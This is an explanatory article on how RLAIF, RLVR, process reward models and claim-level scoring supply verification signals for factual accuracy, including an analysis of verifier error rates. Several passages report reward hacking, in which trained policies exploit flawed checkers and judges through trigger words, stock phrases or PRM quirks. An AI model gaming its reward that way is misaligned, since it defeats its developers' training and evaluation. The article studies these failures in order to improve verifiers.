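# RLAIF, RLVR and process supervision as sources of verification signals for factual accuracy

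## What are RLAIF, RLVR and process supervision, and what does each one check?

A large language model is trained in two phases. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text, picking up grammar, facts and many errors. In post-training, developers adjust the model to make its answers more useful, less harmful or more often right. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a checker scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

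Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and process supervision are three ways to score a language model's output. In RLAIF, another language model scores the answers. In RLVR, a fixed test scores them, for example by comparing them with a known answer. Process supervision scores each step of the model's reasoning, whereas an outcome reward scores only the final answer.

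Researchers developed RLAIF, RLVR and process supervision mainly to make models harmless, or good at mathematics and code. Their effect on factual accuracy is less obvious, but it matters because models hallucinate, meaning they make plausible statements that are false or unsupported. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. A training signal that separated right dates from wrong ones could push a model toward the right one, or at least toward abstention, which means saying "I don't know". Whether any of these methods supplies that signal depends on what it checks.

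### The training loop

The policy is the model being trained. The verifier is the rule, program, other model or person that decides whether an output is correct, and the reward is that decision expressed as a number. Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of an online textbook, summarizes the training as sampling several answers to each of many questions, adjusting the model toward the correct ones, and repeating the process on the same questions.

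The verifier is the only part of this cycle that can separate true answers from false ones. If it accepts an invented birthday, the update reinforces that answer as much as it would have reinforced the real date.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common recipe for the update. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on a model for mathematics. The older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network, about as large as the policy, to estimate how well an answer ought to score. GRPO does without that network. It draws a group of answers to the same question and compares each one's reward with the group's average:

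$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $A_i$ is the answer's advantage. Suppose the policy gives four answers and the verifier accepts one, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The accepted answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each rejected answer gets about -0.58. The algorithm then raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the accepted answer and lowers it in the other three, while limiting how much one update can change the policy.

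If the verifier accepts all four answers, or none, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from that question. A single accepted answer gets a larger advantage in a larger group. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes groups of 16, in which a single accepted answer earns an advantage of about +3.87. This is useful when the policy happens on a hard fact, but it strongly reinforces a wrong answer when the verifier accepts one by mistake.

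A policy trained on reward alone can drift into strange text that happens to score well, so developers usually add a KL penalty to keep the policy close to the model it started from. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far two probability distributions differ. The penalty is roughly the natural logarithm of how many times more likely an answer has become, averaged over the policy's own answers and multiplied by a weight. If training has made an answer ten times more likely, the logarithm is about 2.3, so a weight of 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.23, against a reward of 1 for being right. The weights used in practice vary a lot. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, and *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001.

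Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) tried a range of penalty weights in *Tülu 3*. With weak penalties, the models moved further from their starting point and their average benchmark score typically fell, even though the rewards came from simple rules. The penalty also partly protects against reward hacking, in which a model earns a higher reward without getting better at what the reward should measure. However, it does not distinguish true answers from false ones, so if the starting model strongly favours a wrong date, correcting it incurs the same penalty as any other change of that size.

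### Where the methods came from

The common ancestor is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the usual pipeline. People first write good answers for the policy to imitate. Raters then compare pairs of outputs and mark the better one, since comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. Developers fit a reward model to those choices, and the policy trains against the reward model. The standard fit assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

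$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

An answer that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a 2-point lead raises that to 88%. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 5 to every score would fit the data equally well, and no point on the scale means "true".

Liu and colleagues illustrate the data with a question about the president of South Africa. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change, and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, which was accurate but also longer, more careful and more courteous. The label does not record which of these qualities led the rater to choose it.

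In RLAIF, a language model compares answers in place of a person. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic coined the name in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They gave a language model a prompt, two answers and a written principle, and had it pick the better answer as a multiple-choice question. They trained a reward model on these choices, then trained the policy against that reward model. The AI labels covered only harmlessness, and the helpfulness labels still came from people, so the original RLAIF did not check facts. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), researchers at Google later extended AI labels to summarisation and helpfulness. They also tried a direct form, in which an LLM judge (a language model prompted to grade or compare outputs) scores each answer from 1 to 10 and the score is used as the reward.

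*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes verdicts that extend the designers' own judgement, verdicts that serve as evidence, and verdicts that carry authority. It applies this distinction to AI feedback too. On factual questions, it only makes sense to treat a verdict as evidence, because no judge, human or AI, has the authority to decide a fact such as someone's date of birth.

RLVR replaces the learned reward model with a function that checks the answer. Lambert and colleagues, who introduced the term, kept the RLHF objective but gave 10 points for a correct answer and none otherwise. About half of their roughly 30,000 training prompts were mathematics problems, for which the function compared the final answer with a key. The rest were instructions with constraints that a program can test. Lambert recounts that the team first planned to call the rewards "ground truth", but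 some checks involve no single true answer, since many different programs can pass the same unit tests. For factual questions, "verifiable" therefore means only that a check exists, not that the truth is known.

The idea behind RLVR is older than the name, but *DeepSeek-R1* made it prominent. An early version of the model, R1-Zero, was trained only with rule-based rewards for correct answers and proper formatting. Its accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek's researchers did not use neural reward models for the reasoning tasks because they had observed reward hacking with such models in large-scale training.

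Process supervision grew out of a different concern, that a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran the first comprehensive comparison of feedback on reasoning steps with feedback on final answers alone, using grade-school mathematics. The two produced about as many right answers, but the reasoning behind those answers differed. Among problems with a correct final answer, the best model trained by reinforcement learning directly on final answers, starting from only a few worked examples, still had a faulty step in 12.4% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a model trained with step-level rewards. These figures are uncertain because the human raters often disagreed. The 12.4% becomes 2.1% if both raters had to find an error and 22.8% if one was enough.

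In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI applied the idea to harder problems. They collected 800,000 human labels on individual reasoning steps and trained a process reward model (PRM) to score each step. When the PRM picked the best of many sampled solutions to each problem in a set of competition problems, its pick was correct 78.2% of the time. They deliberately did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions, so this figure shows how well the PRM selects solutions, not what happens to a policy that learns from a PRM's scores.

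### Three separate questions

The terms RLAIF, RLVR and process supervision each describe a different aspect of verification, so the methods aren't direct alternatives. "AI feedback" means that an AI model judges the output. "Verifiable" means that the output can be compared with a firm reference. "Process" means that the steps leading to an answer are judged.

A verdict can also cover a single claim, rather than a whole answer or a reasoning step. Long answers usually mix true and false statements, so *FActScore* (2023), a method for evaluating long texts, breaks an answer into atomic claims, each a single checkable statement. It then calculates the answer's factual precision, which is the share of those claims that the evidence supports. Claim-level scoring started as a way to evaluate models, but the score can also serve as a reward.

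| Method | Who or what gives the verdict? | What does it judge? | What does it compare that with? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People, usually through a reward model trained on their choices | A whole answer, against a rival answer | The rater's knowledge and preferences |
| RLAIF | A language model | A whole answer, often against a rival answer | Written principles and the judge's memory, meaning what it absorbed in training |
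| RLVR | A rule or program | Usually the final answer; for code, how the program behaves | An answer key, unit tests or a stated constraint |
| Process supervision | People, or a PRM trained on step labels | Each reasoning step | The problem, the earlier steps and sometimes a reference solution |
| Claim-level scoring | People or a language model | Each atomic claim | Retrieved text or another chosen source |

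The rows show typical cases, and developers mix them freely. The finished *DeepSeek-R1* model, for example, combined RLVR and RLAIF in the same training run. It learned from rule-based rewards on reasoning problems and, on general questions, from a reward model trained on 66,000 pairs of answers that another model, DeepSeek-V3, had compared. Training used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer exposure risked reward hacking.

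Process supervision can use either a learned judge or a fixed test. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a process reward model (PRM) predicts whether a step is right, and so brings back the opacity and risk of gaming that RLVR had removed for final answers. It instead proposes a program that checks steps against declared types. *VeriGate* (2026) adds that policies can exploit systematic quirks in PRM scores. With respect to reward hacking, a PRM is therefore more like an LLM judge than an answer key.

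### One flawed answer under each method

Kalai and colleagues also asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered *Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning*, and said it was completed at Carnegie Mellon University in 2002. The university is right, but the title is invented and the year should be 2001.

An RLVR check with the true title as its key correctly gives this answer 0, but it also gives 0 to "I don't know". In the group of four above, an abstention would have had the same advantage as a fabricated title, -0.58, while a guess has some chance of scoring 1. Kalai and colleagues hold this style of grading largely responsible for the hallucinations that survive post-training. The check covers only what is in its key, so if the question had been about the university, the same answer could have received full reward despite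 its made-up title.

Checking facts is harder for an LLM judge that compares two answers. DeepSeek's chatbot placed the dissertation at Harvard in 2005, under the title *Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning*. That title and ChatGPT's are both false, but a forced comparison still produces a winner. Presumably ChatGPT's answer would win because it has the right university and a nearer year, and training would then make its invented title more likely. Scoring each answer from 1 to 10 avoids the forced choice, but it doesn't help much if the judge learned nothing about the dissertation in training. The judge can then use little more than whether the title sounds plausible, which it does. A crowd worker in RLHF has the same problem until they look up the dissertation.

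Claim-level scoring splits the answer into its title, its university and its year. A biography that gives Carnegie Mellon and 2001 supports only one of these three claims, the university. A score of one in three is fairer than 0, but an answer that gave only the university would have a factual precision of 100% without answering the question.

The score also measures agreement with the biography rather than truth, since *FActScore* explicitly tests only whether a given source supports a claim. If the biography misprinted the year as 2002, ChatGPT's year would pass. If the biography left out the title, the real title would count as unsupported. *HalluLens* (2025) recommends "factuality" for agreement with established world knowledge and "hallucination" for inconsistency with the prompt or the training data, while Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination" for plausible falsehoods. The dispute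 is partly about words, but the choice matters in practice because a policy rewarded for matching a page is also rewarded for repeating the page's errors. The same is true of an answer key, which is also a source in this sense.

Process supervision needs reasoning steps to check. Suppose the policy had written that Kalai studied at Carnegie Mellon, that Kalai worked on the theory of machine learning, and that the dissertation therefore had the title above. A PRM might give these three steps probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.2 of being correct. Lightman and colleagues score a solution by multiplying its step probabilities, which here gives about 0.17. The low probability for the third step shows where the problem is.

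The correction that reaches the policy is less precise than that. The step-level version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* normalises the step rewards across the group, then sets each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised rewards from its own step to the end. For example, if two sampled answers have step rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so every 1 becomes +1 and every 0 becomes -1. The first step of the second answer then gets an advantage of 1 - 1 - 1 = -1, so training makes that step less likely, even though it is correct, because the steps after it were wrong.

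A checker can derive a step in algebra from the line before, but it has to look up a fact such as the title of a dissertation. *PRO-Step* (2026) observes that research on PRMs has concentrated on formal reasoning. It argues that when a model works from retrieved documents, each step needs two verdicts, one on whether the logic holds and one on whether the retrieved passages support it.

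## How accurate must a verifier be for training on it to help?

Answer keys, LLM judges and PRMs all reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones. A verifier's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts. A perfect verifier has a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 0%, while a coin flip has 50% for both. These two rates and the policy's starting accuracy give a rough estimate of the result of training.

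### The policy that training aims for

For a single question, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $y$ runs over the possible answers, $r(y)$ is an answer's reward, $\pi_0(y)$ is its probability before training, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence from the starting model. Liu and colleagues give this as the usual objective in RLHF, and RLVR keeps it. To solve it, define a new distribution

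$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Substituting this into the objective gives $\beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. This policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

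If the reward is 1 for accepted answers and 0 for the rest, every accepted answer gets the same multiplier, $e^{1/\beta}$, and rejected answers get none. At $\beta = 1$ the multiplier is only 2.7. At 0.04, the weight in *DeepSeekMath*, it is about 72 billion. With a weak penalty, rejected answers thus practically disappear, and accepted answers keep their proportions relative to each other. The policy's accuracy approaches the share of accepted answers that are correct:

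$$\text{accuracy} \to \frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

where $p$ is the starting accuracy. Suppose that 30 of every 100 starting answers are correct and the verifier accepts 90% of those, or 27. If it also accepts 20% of the 70 wrong answers, or 14, the accuracy approaches 27/41, about 66%. With an FPR of 5% it accepts only 3.5 wrong answers per 100, and the accuracy approaches 27/30.5, about 89%.

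| Starting accuracy | TPR | FPR | Accuracy at the optimum, weak penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 20% | 66% |
| 30% | 90% | 5% | 89% |
| 30% | 45% | 5% | 79% |
| 30% | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| 5% | 90% | 20% | 19% |
| 5% | 90% | 5% | 49% |

Training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by TPR/FPR, the rate at which the verifier accepts correct answers divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. The signal therefore helps only if the TPR is higher than the FPR. If the two are equal, accuracy doesn't change, no matter how many answers the verifier accepts. If the FPR is higher, training makes the policy less accurate.

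False positives do more harm than false negatives. Starting from a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, losing 45 points of TPR does as much damage as adding 5 points of FPR. Starting accuracy also matters a lot, which is a problem for obscure facts, where it tends to be low. A verifier that raises a policy's accuracy from 30% to 89% would raise it to only 49% if the policy started at 5%. An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, so training can't teach the policy a date it never produces, however accurate the verifier is.

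### How often real verifiers err

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) collects results from 58 studies of verifier errors. Rules that compare a final answer with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers, for instance when the answer is "1/2" and the key has "0.5". On average, these rules accept 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but 35% to 58% on general science questions. Model verifiers mostly err by accepting wrong answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while an LLM verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

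With a starting accuracy of 30%, the formula gives 100% for that rule and about 52% for that LLM. The rule also does better in actual training, though accuracy stays well below 100%. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, on both kinds of reward. The model's average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 25.2% to 41.1% with a rule-based checker and to 29.6% with an LLM judge. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, rose from 12.6% to 15.9% with the rule but fell to 8.7% with the judge.

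### Random errors mostly slow learning

The formula assumes that the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same answer. If it instead errs at random, independently each time it grades an answer, a wrong answer that passes once will usually fail the next time. Training then depends on each answer's average reward, which is the TPR for correct answers and the FPR for wrong ones, and the odds of a correct answer grow by a factor of $e^{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})/\beta}$. With a TPR of 90%, an FPR of 20% and $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is about 1,100, and accuracy rises from 30% to above 99%, compared with 66% for fixed verdicts with the same error rates.

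*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models GRPO training in terms of J, the verifier's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. In this model, wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. The size of J mainly affects the speed of learning, so training at J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier (J = 1).

They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B without a KL penalty on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipping some of the unit tests' verdicts. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

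| J | FPR | Correct answers rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| -0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The turning point is at J = 0, as expected from the theory. The claim that noisy runs end up in the same place as clean ones is less secure, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped after 1,410 steps. Training budgets are also finite, so in practice slower learning can leave the model worse when training ends. A KL penalty makes the gap permanent, because the policy settles at a point that depends on J.

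The effect of verifier errors also depends on how they are distributed within a group of answers. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems. In some runs, they inverted all the rewards in randomly chosen groups. With up to 20% of groups inverted, accuracy late in training stayed within 1 point of clean training, and at 30% it was about 2 points lower. Inverting a group reverses every advantage in it, so when 20% of groups are inverted, the average update still has the right direction and 60% of its strength. Inverting the rewards of individual answers scrambles the ranking within a group, and doing so at a rate of 10% lowered the peak score from 0.900 to 0.864. With just 90 validation problems and few repeats, differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

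Tolerance for noise also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, although J was still 0.4.

### Systematic errors can grow during training

A systematic error depends on a feature of the question or answer, such as its format or a particular phrase. If the policy can produce that feature, it can learn to trigger the error. For example, an LLM judge that accepts any plausible dissertation title makes a systematic error.

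*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) built such flaws into a perfect checker for decimal sums and trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B with it. One version accepted answers that were close to the true sum, and its false positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned the same reward, so learning stalled. When the checker accepted close answers on only one side of the true sum, the false positive rate before training was lower, but the final result was worse.

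In another version, the checker accepted any answer that contained a certain word. Training without this flaw reached 85.6% accuracy. With "Certainly" as the word, accuracy stalled at 64.3%, and with "python" it fell to 0.6%. The results differed because answers that began with "Certainly" still contained mostly correct arithmetic, whereas the "python" answers contained code followed by a made-up result. Egashira and colleagues found that a trigger word does the most harm when it is common at the start of training and the answers containing it are worse than average. A rare trigger that comes with bad answers tends to disappear by itself.

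Systematic rejections did less damage. When the checker rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the sums. The exception is a checker that rejects every answer in one subject area, because the model then has nothing to learn from in that area.

Similar failures occur with LLM judges that nobody deliberately corrupted. Gupta and Joshi report a case where 94% of a policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", because the judge tended to accept it. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a model that predicted their results. The policy peaked at 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge, but with a 4-billion-parameter judge it peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the judge's scores kept rising. A verifier can also get worse as the models it checks get stronger, even when no policy is trained against it. Gupta and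 Joshi cite a verifier without access to reference answers whose FPR rose from 32% to 83% in this way.

Some systematic errors do not grow during training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) followed three families of models trained on unit tests that let some faulty programs through. The share of these false positives did not increase in any family, though close to half of the reward that leaked through went to programs with real bugs. An FPR measured before training is therefore hard to interpret on its own and needs to be measured again on the trained policy's outputs, against a better check.

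Wrong answer keys, such as a misprinted date, are systematic errors too. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on keys made from the model's own mistakes. Earlier work had found little harm from such keys, but Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong keys could be correct, and removed them. When trained only on the remaining wrong keys, the model scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than when trained on correct ones. It also earned a 149% higher average reward during training, because its old mistakes were easy to repeat.

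*Noisy Data is Destructive* and *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* conflict less than their titles suggest. Zhu and Kang measured a loss of 1.5 points with 10% of answer keys wrong, close to the small losses that Plesner and colleagues saw at low noise. But natural errors can be much more common. When Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, they had to correct 62%. Five models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher when trained on the corrected examples than on the originals.

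### Graded rewards sharpen the policy's preferences

With a binary reward, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor. A graded reward makes this factor larger for higher-scoring answers, so the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring answers as the penalty weakens.

Suppose a judge gives the real title of a dissertation 0.8 and a more impressive invented title 0.9. At $\beta = 0.04$, training multiplies the odds of the invented title over the real one by $e^{2.5}$, or about 12. At $\beta = 0.01$, the factor is about 22,000. A binary reward that accepts everything above 0.7 would still wrongly accept the invented title, but training would leave the odds between the two titles unchanged.

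Binary rewards are also harder to game in small steps, such as by making vaguer claims to raise a factuality score, which is one reason *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* uses an all-or-nothing reward. However, a binary reward cannot distinguish an answer with one small error from one that is entirely invented. A graded reward can, which is useful if the grades are accurate.

This contrast holds for the optimum, which GRPO does not necessarily reach. In Rad and colleagues' model, one accepted answer, normally the one that was most likely at the start, eventually displaces the others. If a consistent checker accepts both a true date and a false one that was more likely at the start, training could therefore eliminate the true date.

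### Correcting for known error rates

If a verifier's errors are random and their rates are known, developers can adjust the reward to correct for them. Cai and colleagues subtract the FPR from each reward and divide by J (TPR - FPR). With an FPR of 10% and a TPR of 80%, an accepted answer gets (1 - 0.1)/0.7, or about 1.29, and a rejected one gets about -0.14. The average reward is then 1 for a correct answer (0.8 × 1.29 - 0.2 × 0.14) and 0 for a wrong one, as with a perfect verifier. The adjustment has to bypass GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it.

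A second correction needs only the share of correct answers that the verifier rejects. Developers can estimate this during training by having a small LLM recheck a sample of the rejections. In a test with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on their format. Uncorrected training lowered the model's average from 20.3% to 17.6%, even though J was positive for both kinds of format. With the second correction, the average rose to 31.9%. The benefit was smaller with a real rule-based checker: the correction and rechecking together raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 41.1% to 43.1%.

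*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) derives a related correction, which is exact for a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation and approximate for GRPO itself. These methods correct for errors on average, so they help less when the errors follow a pattern. Zhu and Kang tested Cai and colleagues' second correction on a dataset with 50% wrong answer keys, and it did not reliably beat plain GRPO even when given the true error rates.

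Occasional access to a better verifier is more promising. Egashira and colleagues used the perfect verifier on every tenth step, which mostly rescued the runs that had stalled. The collapsing runs needed it on every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept producing the trigger alongside correct reasoning.

### Why random rewards sometimes raise scores

Shao, Li and colleagues reported in 2025 that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. This is unexpected because a verifier that accepts answers at random has J = 0, so training on it should achieve nothing. According to Gupta and Joshi, the gains largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025 problems, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

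One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also found that the untrained model did much worse when its prompts used the official chat format. Much of the apparent improvement was the model getting used to that format. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examined the internals of the trained models and found signs of memorised answers in two Qwen models but none in Llama or OLMo.

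Memorisation may be only part of the explanation. Shao and colleagues attributed the gains to GRPO's limit on the size of each update, which can favour habits that the model already has, such as reasoning in code. Other researchers calculate that this effect is too small to explain them and report gains in models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that random rewards have also made models worse in some experiments.

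*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on prompts that told it to solve a maths problem and show its reasoning, but gave a string of random tokens in place of the problem. Accuracy on real problems still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The prompts and rewards contained no mathematics to learn, so the model must already have had the ability. The paper attributes the gain to some random updates that happen to reinforce useful behaviour that the instruction brings out.

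The same could happen with facts. Random rewards cannot show a policy which of three birthdays is right, but they might make it better at using what it already knows, which would raise its benchmark score. A rising score is therefore weak evidence that the verifier can distinguish true answers from false ones. A clear lead over the same training with random rewards, or with rewards for format alone, would be stronger evidence. The wrong keys in Zhu and Kang's experiment improved the model's first-attempt accuracy, but no more than a reward for putting the answer in a box. Gupta and Joshi also recommend testing several families of models on benchmarks newer than the models, but few researchers do this. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

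## Can a model judge factual accuracy from its own knowledge?

An LLM judge with no answer key and no documents can check facts only against what it learned in training. This is the usual situation in RLAIF, and in some newer methods the judge is the policy itself. Rewards from such judges have reduced false claims in several experiments. They work best when the judge is right about facts that the policy gets wrong. However, a policy can also learn to earn higher rewards without becoming more accurate.

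### From a judge's preference to a reward

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure that later researchers often use as a baseline. The experiments used PaLM 2, a Google model family now several generations old.

The policy generates two answers to the same prompt. The judge receives both, along with instructions that describe a good answer, and generates a short comparison. It then receives this comparison as part of a second prompt and must output the number of the better answer, "1" or "2". The label is the pair of probabilities the judge assigns to these two tokens, such as 0.6 and 0.4, so it also records how close the decision was.

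The order of the two answers affects the judge's verdict. When Lee and colleagues swapped the answers, the largest judge chose the same position again in 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so in 56%. They therefore queried the judge once in each order and averaged the results.

Next, a reward model learns to predict the labels, and the policy trains against its scores with a KL penalty. The reward model is trained only on answers from the starting policy, so its scores become less reliable as the policy changes. The direct version avoids this by having the judge score each new answer. The reward is the average of the possible scores from 1 to 10, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, and rescaled. In summarisation, people preferred the direct version to the reward-model version in 60% of comparisons when both used a judge of the same size.

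RLAIF did about as well as RLHF. People preferred its summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 73% for RLHF, and split evenly between the two in direct comparisons. Both methods produced longer summaries, which accounted for part of the gain. Correcting for length lowers the figures to 59% and 61%.

### Why agreement with people is not accuracy

Lee and colleagues also measured how often each reward model ranked two summaries the same way a person had. The model trained on human labels matched the person's ranking 79.3% of the time, and the model trained on AI labels matched it 74.2% of the time. Human raters of these summaries agree with each other about 73% to 77% of the time, so neither figure could have been much higher.

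Both figures measure preference, though. Suppose raters see 100 pairs of answers, one true and one false, and pick the true answer in 70 pairs. A judge that always copies the raters has 100% agreement with them but 70% accuracy, while a judge that always picks the true answer has 100% accuracy but 70% agreement. Developers who chose the judge with higher agreement would get the less accurate one.

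Agreement doesn't even reliably predict which policy people will prefer. Lee and colleagues trained two reward models on AI labels, and the one with 77.9% agreement produced a less popular policy than the one with 74.2%.

They have little evidence on factual accuracy. They noticed that RLHF summaries sometimes contained invented details, such as the author's age, where RLAIF summaries did not. But when people rated 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence without knowing which method had produced them, the difference was not significant. Summarisation is also an easy case because the judge is given the source text, which it would not have when comparing two titles for a dissertation.

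Pairs of answers that differ only in a detail, such as a date, are probably the hardest to judge. In *Curriculum-RLAIF*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model label pairs of summaries that people had also labeled, recording how confident they were in each choice. The model agreed with people less often when they were less confident. Some of this drop may be human error, since people choose less reliably when they are unsure. But the drop matters for RLAIF, where both answers usually come from the same policy and are often very similar.

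### Why checking can be easier than answering

A model may recognise an error that it would not have avoided when answering. As a policy, it has to produce the right answer in one attempt, but as a judge it can examine a finished answer, compare it with alternatives and use extra computation to look for contradictions.

Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues tested this in mathematics in *RLLM*. They trained a policy, Qwen3-1.7B, with several judges that wrote out their reasoning but saw no reference answers, then measured the policy's accuracy on competition problems. They also tested how well the judges could tell the policy's right answers from its wrong ones. If half the answers in that test were right, a judge's J (true positive rate minus false positive rate) equals 2 × accuracy − 1.

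| Judge | Judge's accuracy | Approximate J | Policy's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, the policy's own model | 56.6% | 0.13 | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.3% | 0.41 | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained to judge this policy | 81.1% | 0.62 | 43.4% |

The small model was only slightly better than chance at judging its own answers, but training on its judgments helped. That fits the theory that any positive J is useful. Larger judges helped more. Training the small model as a judge barely changed its accuracy, and the policy then did slightly worse, at 37.8%.

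These gains may not carry over to facts, which a judge can't rederive. A judge can spot some factual errors because they are impossible, such as a dissertation dated before its author was born, but most wrong dates look as plausible as the right one.

### Consistency as a sign of truth

Factual errors often vary between samples, which can help identify them. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday. A model that had learned the date well would probably have repeated it.

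*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) used the consistency of a model's answers as a training signal. GPT-3.5 split each response into atomic claims and rewrote every claim as a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" A small model, Llama-1-7B, then answered each question 20 times, and a program grouped the matching answers. The claim's score was the share of answers in the largest group, so 9 out of 20 gave 0.45. The response's score was the average over its claims.

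Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained Llama-1 to favour the higher-scoring of two answers to the same prompt, without a separate reward model. This cut false claims per biography from 12.2 to 2.9, but correct claims also fell, from 13.8 to 10.6. A second version of the method, which scored claims against Wikipedia, cut false claims to 3.8 and raised correct ones to 14.8.

On medical questions, the confidence signal raised Llama-1's share of correct claims only from 63.0% to 64.2%, while the Wikipedia signal raised it to 70.7%. *FActScore* was used both to grade these results and to produce the Wikipedia-based training signal, so the comparison somewhat favours the Wikipedia version. Human raters confirmed that the Wikipedia version improved accuracy, but they did not check the confidence version.

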